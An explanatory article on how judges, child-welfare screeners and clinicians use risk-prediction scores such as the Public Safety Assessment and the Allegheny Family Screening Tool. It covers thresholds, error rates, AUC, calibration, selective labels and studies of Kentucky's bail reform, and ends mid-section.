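# How judges, welfare workers and clinicians use risk-prediction models, and what the models change

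## What is a risk-prediction model, and where does a human come in?

A risk-prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate the probability of a specific future event. Courts use these models to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again, child-protection agencies to predict whether a child will enter foster care, and hospitals to predict whether a patient is about to become severely ill. In most of these settings, the model produces a number, and a judge, social worker, nurse or doctor decides what to do. Over 60% of the US population lived in places where judges had such a tool for pretrial decisions, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

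To build a model, developers take a large file of past cases whose results are known and look for the combination of facts that best separates people who experienced a particular event, called the target outcome, from people who did not. The target outcome has to be something a database records, so it may differ from what the agency cares about. For example, a court concerned about crime would have to use recorded arrests. The user sees the model's output as a risk score, often a number on a short scale such as 1 to 6 or 1 to 20.

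### One defendant, six steps

A case goes from recorded facts to its end in six steps: a score, a threshold, a recommendation, a human decision, an action and an outcome. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use between arrest and trial, is a convenient first example because its whole formula is public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from roughly 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, an evaluation for New Mexico's courts (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025).

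The PSA uses nine facts: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, past misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the last two years, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to incarceration. It does not use race, employment or address. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each fact and comes from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts in using the tool. For example, an invented defendant is 30 and has been arrested for a non-violent offence, with another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year.

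| Recorded fact | Points for missing court | Points for new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 or older | not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| No felony or violent conviction | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| No older missed court date | 0 | not used |
| No past sentence to incarceration | not used | 0 |
| **Total points** | **4** | **5** |
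| **Score on the 1 to 6 scale** | **4** | **4** |

A separate points total is used to predict arrest for a violent offence. The defendant has two points, and a "violence flag" appears only at four. His pending charge is an accusation, not a conviction, yet it adds more points towards the new-arrest score than any other item. Without it, his new-arrest score would be 2 instead of 4. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to merge the three results into one or work them out by hand, and requires every report to list the person's result on each of the nine factors.

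Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success* states that the PSA gives a score but does not recommend release or detention. The recommendation comes from a local rule, the Release Conditions Matrix, which is a grid with one score down the side, the other along the top, and a level of supervision in each box. The borders between levels are thresholds. A threshold is the score at which a person counts as high risk or an alert fires, and choosing one is a policy decision. For the PSA, a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and other officials sets these thresholds, partly according to how much supervision the jurisdiction can afford.

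Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) assigns the defendant's two scores of 4 to Release Level 2, which means court reminders and a check-in with a case manager at least once a month. Without the pending charge, he would drop to Level 1, which has reminders but no check-ins. Calaveras County, California, uses the same formula, but the *Sample Release Matrix* of its Superior Court and Probation Department puts the same two 4s in Level 1 even with the pending charge.

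The judge comes in at the fourth step. The grid covers only the conditions of release, because the judge has already decided under state law whether to detain the person. Montana's judges may override the grid's recommendation, for instance when the charge is serious or violent. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives a good reason to allow overrides: a person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low. The judge can also weigh what the prosecutor, the defence and any victims say, and whether the person has a job or somewhere to live. The guide nevertheless advises jurisdictions to limit the kinds of exception so that exceptions do not become the norm.

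The action is what actually happens to the defendant, which may not be what the judge ordered. In Montana, a defendant whom one court orders released stays in custody if another court has a warrant or hold on him. The outcome that follows depends partly on how it is defined. For the PSA, a missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. A new arrest also counts as an outcome, whether or not the person committed the offence.

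By the time a judge sees the recommendation, developers have already chosen what the model predicts, a committee has set the score cutoffs, and police officers have made the arrests that supply both the facts the model uses and the outcomes it predicts.

### Scores in child protection and in hospitals

The best-known child-protection model is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since 2016 in the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports suspected neglect or abuse, the software searches the county's records on everyone in the household and returns a score from 1 to 20. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the model predicts whether a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. The call screener sees the result when deciding whether the county will investigate, but the investigator who later visits the family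 never sees it. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" instead of the number and preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven, it preselects no investigation. Supervisors can override either default. The department's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", which is what the agency cares about but not quite what the model predicts. *AI Mismatches* (2025) adds that the model uses foster care within two years as a proxy for long-term maltreatment, while welfare workers concentrate on whether the child is safe now.

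Hospital scores cover much shorter periods. A deterioration score typically estimates the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will need intensive care, suffer a cardiac arrest or die within the next hours or days. A sepsis score estimates the chance that the patient has, or will soon develop, sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software usually recalculates the score as new vital signs and laboratory results enter the electronic record. If the score crosses a threshold, an alert goes to a nurse, a doctor or a dedicated response team, who decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics. The threshold determines how often alerts interrupt staff, and a poor model can interrupt them often. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 outside evaluation in which a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while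 producing alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

### False alarms, missed cases and rare outcomes

Those two percentages describe different errors. A false positive is a person the model flags who does not have, or would not have had, the outcome. A false negative is a person with the outcome whom the model does not flag. The balance between the two depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In an invented example, a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have the condition.

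| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model finds 80% of the sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others, but only 16 of its 114 alerts are correct, about one in seven. Patients without the condition outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than there are true cases. If the same model, with the same error rates, ran on a ward where 200 patients in 1,000 had the condition, it would raise 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, and two in three alerts would be correct.

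Simple accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, does not show the problem. The model's accuracy here is 89.8%, while a program that never raised an alert would score 98%.

The same arithmetic applies when courts try to predict violent crime. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues found that 12.7% of defendants with a PSA violence flag had a new violent case before their original case closed, against 4.7% of those without one. The flag is therefore informative, but roughly seven in eight flagged defendants were false positives. Most of the defendants who had a new violent case were unflagged, because the unflagged group is so much larger. By the study's percentages, about 176 of some 620 such defendants had been flagged.

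Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a hospital requires a higher score before an alert fires, nurses get fewer false alarms but more sick patients go unnoticed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write in *Man and Machine* that whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending should count as "high risk" is a normative question, not an empirical one. The two errors also harm different people, since in court a false positive can deprive a defendant of his liberty and a false negative can endanger someone else. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, an article for defence lawyers in *The Champion*, adds that judges face public anger for releasing the wrong person but rarely face any consequences for detaining the wrong person. Most mistaken detentions are never discovered, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free (the problem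 of selective labels).

### Ranking people and getting the percentages right

Since each threshold gives a different mix of errors, researchers usually summarise a model with the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For missed court dates in New Mexico, the PSA's AUC was 0.713, so the person who missed court had the higher score in about 71 of 100 such pairs, again counting ties as half.

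An AUC measures how often a model orders pairs correctly, not how often decisions are wrong. The rate of wrong decisions depends on the threshold and on how common the outcome is, so The Champion's article is wrong to infer from AUCs of this size that even the best tools "err 30 to 40 percent of the time". A high AUC also doesn't guarantee useful alerts. The invented hospital model, treated as a plain yes-or-no alert, has an AUC of 0.85, but six of its seven alerts are false.

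The AUC also doesn't measure whether the percentages are right. Halving all of a model's probabilities would make them wrong but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the outcome. A judge who takes a percentage at face value needs the model to be well calibrated.

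A model that is well calibrated in one place may not be in another. Montana prints its own observed rates on its grid, and 46% of people with the highest new-arrest score there stayed free of arrest, compared with 59.6% in the New Mexico study. But among people with a missed-court score of 3, more appeared in Montana (84%) than in New Mexico (72.8%). Some of these differences may come from what each state counts and whom it assesses (the New Mexico sample contained only felony cases), but in practice the same score corresponds to different risks in different places. A court that has just adopted the PSA has no local rates. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, states on its matrix that it uses percentages from the places where the PSA's developers built and tested it, until local data become available.

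### How accurate the court instruments are

Published AUCs for court instruments are modest. The main source for pretrial tools is *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), which reviews 11 studies of six instruments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give its range of AUCs as 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people.

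The two reviews describe these similar figures very differently. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues call the validity of the pretrial tools typically good to excellent, while Fazel and colleagues call that of the sentencing tools poor to moderate. Much of the difference comes from the labels, so the ranges are more informative. Under one convention in criminology, which the New Mexico evaluators follow, anything above 0.71 is good to excellent. Fazel and colleagues refused to use such cut-offs because they vary so much between studies.

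Fazel and colleagues also give reasons to discount the higher values. Small studies and studies co-written by a tool's developers tended to report better performance, and 14 of the 16 large independent studies had a high risk of bias. Only two of the review's 36 studies reported calibration. Both examined Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, and in one of them the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

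Most of these instruments use simple statistics and have little to do with recent artificial intelligence. The PSA's weights appear to be rounded results from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact shifts the odds of an event. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker discloses little about it, also seems to behave much like a weighted sum. They found only one criminal-justice agency, the Pennsylvania parole board, that used a more complex machine-learning model on real cases. Simulations give mixed evidence on whether such models would predict better. One likely reason is that the inputs are few and simple (age, record, pending charges), so a complex method has few additional patterns to find.

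### Three questions that need separate answers

An AUC measures how well a model predicts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate this from whether the model predicts better than people do, and from whether people who have the model decide better than people who do not.

In their notation, the model's prediction is f(X), a fixed function of the recorded facts X. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant things that the judge can see but the file lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. The judge may predict better than the model if U matters more than ε, and worse if ε matters more. The decision D is separate from both predictions, because a judge may also care about deterrence or retribution.

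In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) firmly favor statistical formulas over human judgment. They cite decades of research in which statistical predictions were more accurate than unaided human judgment, and note that a judge usually has only a few minutes to look through a defendant's record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the evidence on judges more mixed. Experiments that give people and models the same short case description leave out much of what a judge would see in court, and researchers who study real decisions have to guess what detained defendants would have done if released.

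A formula that wins that comparison may still change nothing if judges disregard it, and it may do harm if they follow it where it is wrong and override it where it is right. A mediocre model, on the other hand, could improve decisions by supplying something the worker lacked. One reason Allegheny County gives for adopting its tool is that call screeners had access to years of records on each family but could not efficiently review them all. Even a better-informed decision helps only if the action that follows it works, and a person's predicted risk does not measure how much an action would change their outcome (the treatment effect). For example, the PSA can place a man in the group that gets monthly check-ins without offering any evidence that check-ins will get him to court.

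Answering the third question requires comparing decisions made with and without the model, and the result may have little to do with the model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in an employment service, in which researchers randomised caseworkers' access to a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions.

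## How can anyone tell whether a model improved decisions?

The best-known estimate of what a risk-prediction model could do for a court comes from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases and calculated what would have happened if it had made the decisions instead of judges. It could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduced the jail rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could also have reduced both by smaller amounts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.

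The simulated gains come from jailing defendants strictly in order of predicted risk. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, stricter New York judges took their extra detainees from across the range of predicted risk, rather than jailing the next-riskiest defendants after those jailed by lenient judges. Judges also tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous. Filling the same number of jail places by predicted risk alone can therefore prevent more missed hearings, provided the algorithm's predictions also hold for the people judges jailed.

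### Defendants whom the judge kept in jail

That proviso is hard to check because the algorithm would release some people whom judges detained, and the data contain no outcomes for them. This is called the selective labels problem. A simulation can fill the gap by assuming that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charge and record. If the judge jailed him because of something not in his file, such as a threat he made in the courtroom, he was riskier than those defendants, and the simulation underestimates the risk of releasing him.

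Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a way around this in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their method, called contraction, uses the differences between lenient and strict judges. In a hypothetical courthouse that assigns cases at random, all judges get similar defendants. Out of every 100, a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 miss court, and a strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss court. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90 releases, because their outcomes are all on record and none has to be guessed, and removes the 20 that the algorithm ranks as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 70 people, the same number the strict judge released. If fewer than 12 of them missed court, the algorithm picked its 20 detainees better than the strict judge picked her additional ones.

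Contraction can simulate jailing more people, but not releasing any of the ten defendants whom the lenient judge held, so the algorithm's results benefit from whatever that judge noticed about those ten. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to simulate a complete release policy, which had to cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For these defendants, they ran the simulation under several assumptions about how much the judges had relied on information missing from the data.

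In the same courthouse, comparing the two judges also gives a range for how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released. If the lenient judge had released all 100 defendants, between 20 and 30 would have missed court, because only ten outcomes are unknown. The strict judge's defendants are similar, so the same range applies to them. Twelve of the 70 she released missed court, so between 8 and 18 of the 30 she jailed would have done so. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied this reasoning to the New York cases, separately for each tenth of the range of predicted risk. They also checked that cases were assigned to judges close to randomly, by comparing the defendants of strict and lenient judges who sat in the same courtroom on the same shift, weekday and month.

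### What the judge was trying to achieve

Even with complete data on outcomes, the simulation would still measure judges' decisions by one outcome, while a judge may have other aims, such as preventing violence in particular, sparing young defendants or avoiding racial disparities. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may have underestimated the risk, or may have judged it correctly but thought jail would be worse for him.

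Bail is a relatively good setting for this comparison because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked some of the other aims directly. In their simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains could also be achieved while reducing racial disparities.

Rambachan and Ludwig used a more demanding test, under which a judge counts as mistaken only if no combination of preferences and private information could make her decisions consistent with accurate predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases some defendants from a high-risk group, and 40% of them miss court. She also jails some defendants from a low-risk group, at most 25% of whom would have missed court if released. No single standard of acceptable risk fits both choices, so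 she must be misjudging risk in at least one of the groups.

The 25 judges with the most cases heard 243,118 between them, and at least 20% of these judges failed this test. They typically treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. The test found no contradiction for the other judges, but that doesn't show that they predicted well.

The test still depends on an assumption about judges' aims. Rambachan and Ludwig let a judge's standard vary only with a few recorded facts (race, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony). If a judge is more lenient with married defendants, and married defendants also differ in their risk, she could fail the test without making any prediction mistakes. The result is therefore evidence of mistakes only if one accepts the list of permitted aims. The cases date from 2008 to 2013, before New York substantially changed its bail law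 in 2019.

### Comparing decisions made with and without a score

Both New York studies estimate what a court would gain if it always followed the algorithm's recommendations. Rambachan and Ludwig call this a thought exercise, since in practice the judge makes the final decision. A judge who follows a recommendation only when she already agrees with it will get the same results as before. A judge who accepts the recommendations to detain but ignores the recommendations to release will jail more people. The simulated 24.7% gain measures how much room for improvement there was. Finding out how much of that gain a real court would achieve requires comparing judges who have the score with judges who do not.

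The most direct method is to randomise whether the decision-maker sees the model's score in each case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that did this in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge got a printout of the Public Safety Assessment scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer cases into one group. In both groups the judge had the police officer's sworn account of the arrest and whatever the lawyers told her.

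Only chance separates the groups, so a consistent difference between them must come from the printout. But a trial like this measures only the effect of giving that printout to those judges. The printout contained scores, a recommendation and a summary of the defendant's record, so if decisions change, researchers cannot tell from the comparison which item changed them. Trials also need many cases, especially when the outcome is rare. In the first year of the Dane County data, only 109 of 1,891 defendants had a new violent case.

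Many courts adopt a score for everyone at once, which rules out a randomized trial. Researchers can instead compare decisions before and after the change, but something else may have changed at the same time. For example, New York's 2019 reform would have shifted bail decisions in a court that introduced a score that year, even without the score. The usual remedy is to subtract the change in a similar place that did not adopt the score. In an invented case, the release rate rises from 60% to 68% in the adopting county and from 60% to 65% in its neighbours, so the estimated effect is 3 percentage points rather than 8. This assumes that, without the score, the adopting county's release rate would have risen by as much as its neighbours' did. Similar trends in earlier years make the assumption more believable but cannot prove it. If the county adopts text reminders along with the score, the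 estimate will also include the effect of the reminders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, among which before-and-after comparisons are common. The reviewers judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias.

Sometimes a policy creates a comparison group. Albright (2024) used a natural experiment to separate the effect of an algorithm's recommendation from the effect of its prediction. Bail judges received the recommendations in some cases but not in others.

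Thresholds offer another such opportunity. In Allegheny County, a family needs a score of at least 18 to trigger the high-risk protocol. Families who score 17 and 18 are probably much alike, so if the share investigated jumps between those scores, the protocol is the likely cause. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, can be nearly as convincing as a trial if nobody adjusts scores to get a family over the line and no other rule applies at the same point. Call screeners have a score on both sides of the line, so the design measures the effect of the label or the default, not the effect of having a score at all. It also applies only to borderline families, not to those with a score of 3 or 20. The design is weaker on a short scale, because defendants who score 3 and 4 out of 6 may differ a good deal in their actual risk.

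The New York studies used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. This method helps to establish what would have happened to defendants near the margin between jail and release, and therefore whether a judge or an algorithm chooses better at the same release rate. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova and colleagues used it to evaluate judges' overrides. But the method cannot show how a risk score would change judges' decisions if none of them has one. It also reveals little about defendants whom every judge would jail.

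### Measuring a change in errors

In a trial of a risk model, researchers can easily measure whether judges released fewer people and whether fewer defendants had a new arrest. But a judge can always reduce new arrests by jailing more people, so neither measure is enough to tell whether her decisions improved. That depends on whether she jailed the right people. The selective labels problem makes this hard to check, because researchers can't observe whether the people she jailed would have been arrested if released.

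*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) proves that a randomised trial can measure how much the score changes the number of mistakes judges make, even though it cannot measure the number itself. The table shows how, using invented figures for a trial with 1,000 cases in each group.

| Invented trial, 1,000 cases per group | Without score | With score | Change |
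|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 550 | −50 |
| Released, new arrest (false negatives) | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Released, no new arrest (true negatives) | 450 | 420 | −30 |
| Jailed | 400 | 450 | +50 |
| Jailed, would have had no new arrest (false positives) | unknown | unknown | +30 |
| All errors | unknown | unknown | +10 |

The false negatives are on record, and they fall from 15% to 13% of all cases with the score. The change in false positives can be worked out from the people who would have no new arrest if released. The judge releases some of them, who are the true negatives, and jails the rest, who are the false positives. Because of random assignment, both groups contain the same number of such people, apart from chance. The judge releases 450 of them without the score and 420 with it, so the judge must jail 30 more with the score. False positives therefore rise by 3% of all cases,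 whatever the total number of such people is.

If N is 700, the score raises false positives from 250 to 280 and total errors from 400 to 410. If N is 600, it raises false positives from 150 to 180 and total errors from 300 to 310. The trial's data are consistent with any N from 450 to 850, so the judges' error rate without the score could be anything from 15% to 55%. The score adds one percentage point to that rate whatever N is.

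Whether that makes the score harmful depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a false negative a weight of 1 and a false positive a weight of ℓ, so in this example the weighted total of errors changes by −2 + 3ℓ points. With equal weights, the score makes things slightly worse. It is an improvement if a needless jailing is considered less than two-thirds as bad as a new arrest. The researchers report which values of ℓ favour which system and leave the choice of ℓ to the reader.

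That one-point increase could also be due to chance. With 1,000 cases per group, its margin of error would be about six points in either direction, so a real trial with these results would not show whether the model did modest good or modest harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to interim data from Dane County, where the choice was between cash bail and release on a signature, and found no significant change in either kind of error.

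The proof requires two conditions besides random assignment. First, the score must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if a judge told a defendant that he had scored 6 out of 6 and hearing the score changed his behaviour. Second, a judge's decision in one case must not depend on whether she had a score in earlier cases.

The method is less informative about an algorithm that decides alone, because no group in the trial had its cases decided that way. When the judge and the algorithm disagree about releasing someone, the outcome of release is known only if the judge released that person. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore give only a range for the difference between judge and algorithm, which narrows the more often the two agree.

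Another limitation is that an error is defined only by what a defendant would do if released. Jailing or setting bail for a man who would otherwise be rearrested counts as correct, even if he is rearrested anyway. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) distinguish between defendants who would be rearrested only without cash bail, those who would be rearrested either way, and those who would be rearrested only with it. This requires a stronger assumption, that the researchers know everything relevant that the judge knew. Imai and colleagues could defend it for a second randomised trial, in four Utah counties, because judges there decided from paper files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the files. The assumption would be much less plausible in a courtroom where the judge can see and hear the defendant.

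### How a trial can change the judge's response

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, dispute the assumption that a judge's earlier cases do not affect her later decisions. In Dane County a single judge saw the score in about half of her cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge in that position might disregard the score when she has it, to hold all defendants to the same standard. She might also learn which factors tend to produce a better score and give them the same weight in cases without one. Either habit would shrink the difference between decisions made with and without the score, so the trial would understate the effect of supplying a score in every case.

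Raji and Liu turn the first of these habits into a simple model. When a judge disagrees with a recommendation, the probability that she follows it rises with the share of her past cases that came with a score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this probability is 20% plus 0.4 times the share. A judge with scores in half her cases follows 40% of the recommendations she disagrees with, and a judge with scores in all of them follows 60%. If following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 points, the measured increase in the trial would be 8 points, while the permanent policy would produce an increase of 12.

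A trial could instead overstate a model's effect if it shows a judge scores in only half her cases. When the threshold is low and many defendants come up as high risk, she may stop reacting to the label because she cannot detain or supervise them all. The trial gives her fewer such warnings than the full policy would, so she may react to them more than she would under that policy. A judge may also lose trust in a model after seeing it make mistakes, but she must learn how her cases turned out to see them. For the defendants she jails, she never finds out whether the model was right about what they would have done if released.

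To see how much this could matter, Raji and Liu simulated several judges using the Dane County cases. Changing how the scores were divided among the judges changed the estimated effect on decisions up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges behaved as the model prescribes, so the results show how large the distortion would be if real judges behaved that way, but are not evidence that they do.

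Imai, Jiang and colleagues had tested for influence between cases and found none that was statistically significant. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the kind of influence in their model, where the judge's behaviour depends on the overall share of cases that come with a score. The test rearranges the order in which cases with and without a score arrive, but whatever the order, the judge still has a score for about half of them.

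One recommended design randomises judges as well as cases, so that some judges always have the score, some never do and others have it part of the time. This would measure the effect of exposure to the score directly, but it would require many judges, and the Dane County trial had only one. With one judge in each group, any difference between two groups might only reflect a difference between two judges, and adding thousands of cases would not solve that problem.

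## Do judges set bail differently when they see a risk score?

Judges change their bail decisions when they receive a risk score, but usually by much less than they would if they followed the recommendation that comes with it. Most of the evidence comes from Kentucky and from Dane County, Wisconsin. A 2011 Kentucky law changed how judges across the state received and used scores, and researchers have since studied how the judges responded, how long the response lasted and which defendants benefited. A randomised trial in Dane County gives a cleaner comparison, but covers only that county.

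### Kentucky's checklist and the 2011 law

Kentucky has assessed defendants' risk by formula since 1976, according to McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The version used from March 2011 to mid-2013 was a checklist of 12 questions worth up to 24 points. A pending case added seven points, more than twice as many as any other item. Unlike the PSA, the checklist also added points if the defendant had no verified local address or means of support. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The invented defendant in the PSA example had a pending charge, a misdemeanour conviction and a missed court date. If he also had a verified local address and means of support, he would score 11, a moderate risk.

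A court employee interviewed the defendant, calculated the score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The judge did not see the points, but the employee could mention the risk level (low, moderate or high) along with the alleged offence and the defendant's record. The judge then decided in a few minutes. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of large urban courts, reports that bail hearings there are just as quick, usually taking two to five minutes.

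From 8 June 2011, House Bill 463 required the employee to report the defendant's risk level during this telephone call. It also recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the formula. A judge who wanted money bail for a lower-risk defendant had to give a reason, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) notes that a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

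The legislature wanted to reduce the cost of the state's jails and set the threshold accordingly. About 90% of cases fell in the low and moderate groups, while judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a threshold matching the judges' existing practice would have recommended leniency for scores below 4, not below 14. The law therefore called for far more leniency, but it gave judges little help in telling defendants apart, since nine out of ten came with the same recommendation.

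### More lenient bail, but few extra releases

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the effects of the Kentucky law using records of more than a million criminal cases. In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept's (2020) account of her study. But the share who got out of jail before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

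The first two results can both be true because many defendants who get money bail pay it and go home. If 13 in every 100 defendants no longer face money bail, but ten of those 13 would have paid it anyway, only three more people are released. The difference can be large for those three. McKay describes Keith White, who was arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

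The rise in missed hearings and crime is disappointing compared with the New York simulation, where the gains came from choosing better whom to jail. Kentucky's law encouraged judges to release more people from a group that included almost everybody, and gave them no new reason to detain anyone they would otherwise have released, so one would expect more missed hearings. A reader who thinks judges had been jailing too many people could still consider the law an improvement, despite the rise in missed hearings and crime.

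More than half of the initial change in bail setting had also disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were going back to their old ways, and Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy also noticed them overriding the tool. Albright's 2019 conference slides, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, include a comment from a Kentucky judge who found it hard to defer to a mathematical model without really understanding it. Kentucky also replaced the checklist with a different scoring system in July 2013, so some of the fading may be a response to the new system.

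### Separating the recommendation from the score

House Bill 463 required judges to consider the risk level and attached a recommendation to it on the same day, so Stevenson's estimates cover the combined effect of both changes. Albright tried to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone, using about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She excluded offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the end of those arrests would have changed the mix of defendants.

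Albright's simplest comparison uses high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation, as the control group. Their chances of release without money bail, which she calls lenient bail, stayed about the same. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31% to 46%. That is a big response to an advisory rule, but judges still refused lenient bail to roughly half of the people for whom the law recommended it.

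Some of this increase might not be due to the recommendation. Before June 2011 the risk level was optional, so judges who had never asked for it were now hearing it for the first time. To account for this, Albright compared defendants just above and just below each border between risk levels. The table gives the increase in lenient bail, in percentage points, from just above each border to just below it.

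| Border between risk levels | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| High to moderate (14 points to 13) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Moderate to low (6 points to 5) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

At the upper border, defendants scoring 13 were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those scoring 14 before the law. This was partly because judges who knew the risk level treated "moderate" defendants more leniently than "high" ones, and partly because fewer defendants scoring 13 had a past felony conviction. After the law, those scoring 13 also had the recommendation, while those scoring 14 did not, and the gap nearly doubled. Albright's first estimate of the recommendation's effect on borderline defendants is this increase of 6.2 percentage points. Since 16% of defendants scoring 14 got lenient bail, that is an increase of about 40%.

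Low- and moderate-risk defendants got the same recommendation, so only the label changes at the lower border. The jump there can therefore be used to estimate how often judges were already using the risk levels. If every judge had already been hearing the label, the jump should have been the same before and after. It was 7.9 points before and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the label in about 80% of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9).

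Albright could then correct the first estimate. If the label caused the whole 6.5-point jump at the upper border, and judges used the label in only 80% of cases, its full effect would be about 8.1 points. Extending the label to the other 20% of cases would add at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. Subtracting up to 1.6 points from the first estimate leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation, which means it increased lenient bail for borderline defendants by 30 to 40%.

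These figures are uncertain. The checklist had been used for less than three months when the law took effect, so Albright had few cases from before then, particularly at high scores. The correction also assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both borders, and that judges who did not use them would have responded to them as the others did.

Another of her tests avoids most of these difficulties. It covers people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors: no pending case, no convictions, no missed court dates. Two-thirds of them were already getting lenient bail before the law, and the share rose by about 15 percentage points after it. Judges can hardly have needed the label to see that these defendants were low risk, so something else about the law must have changed their decisions.

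### Who takes the blame for a mistake

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency safer for the judge, who is far more likely to be blamed for a mistaken release than a mistaken detention. McKay quotes Albright as saying that once the legislature has recommended release, it may take some of the blame for a lenient choice.

In her simple model, a judge who sets money bail faces a penalty if the defendant ends up in jail, so the expected penalty is the chance of detention multiplied by the size of that penalty. A judge who grants lenient bail is blamed if the defendant misbehaves, so the expected penalty is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the amount of blame. The judge chooses the option with the smaller expected penalty.

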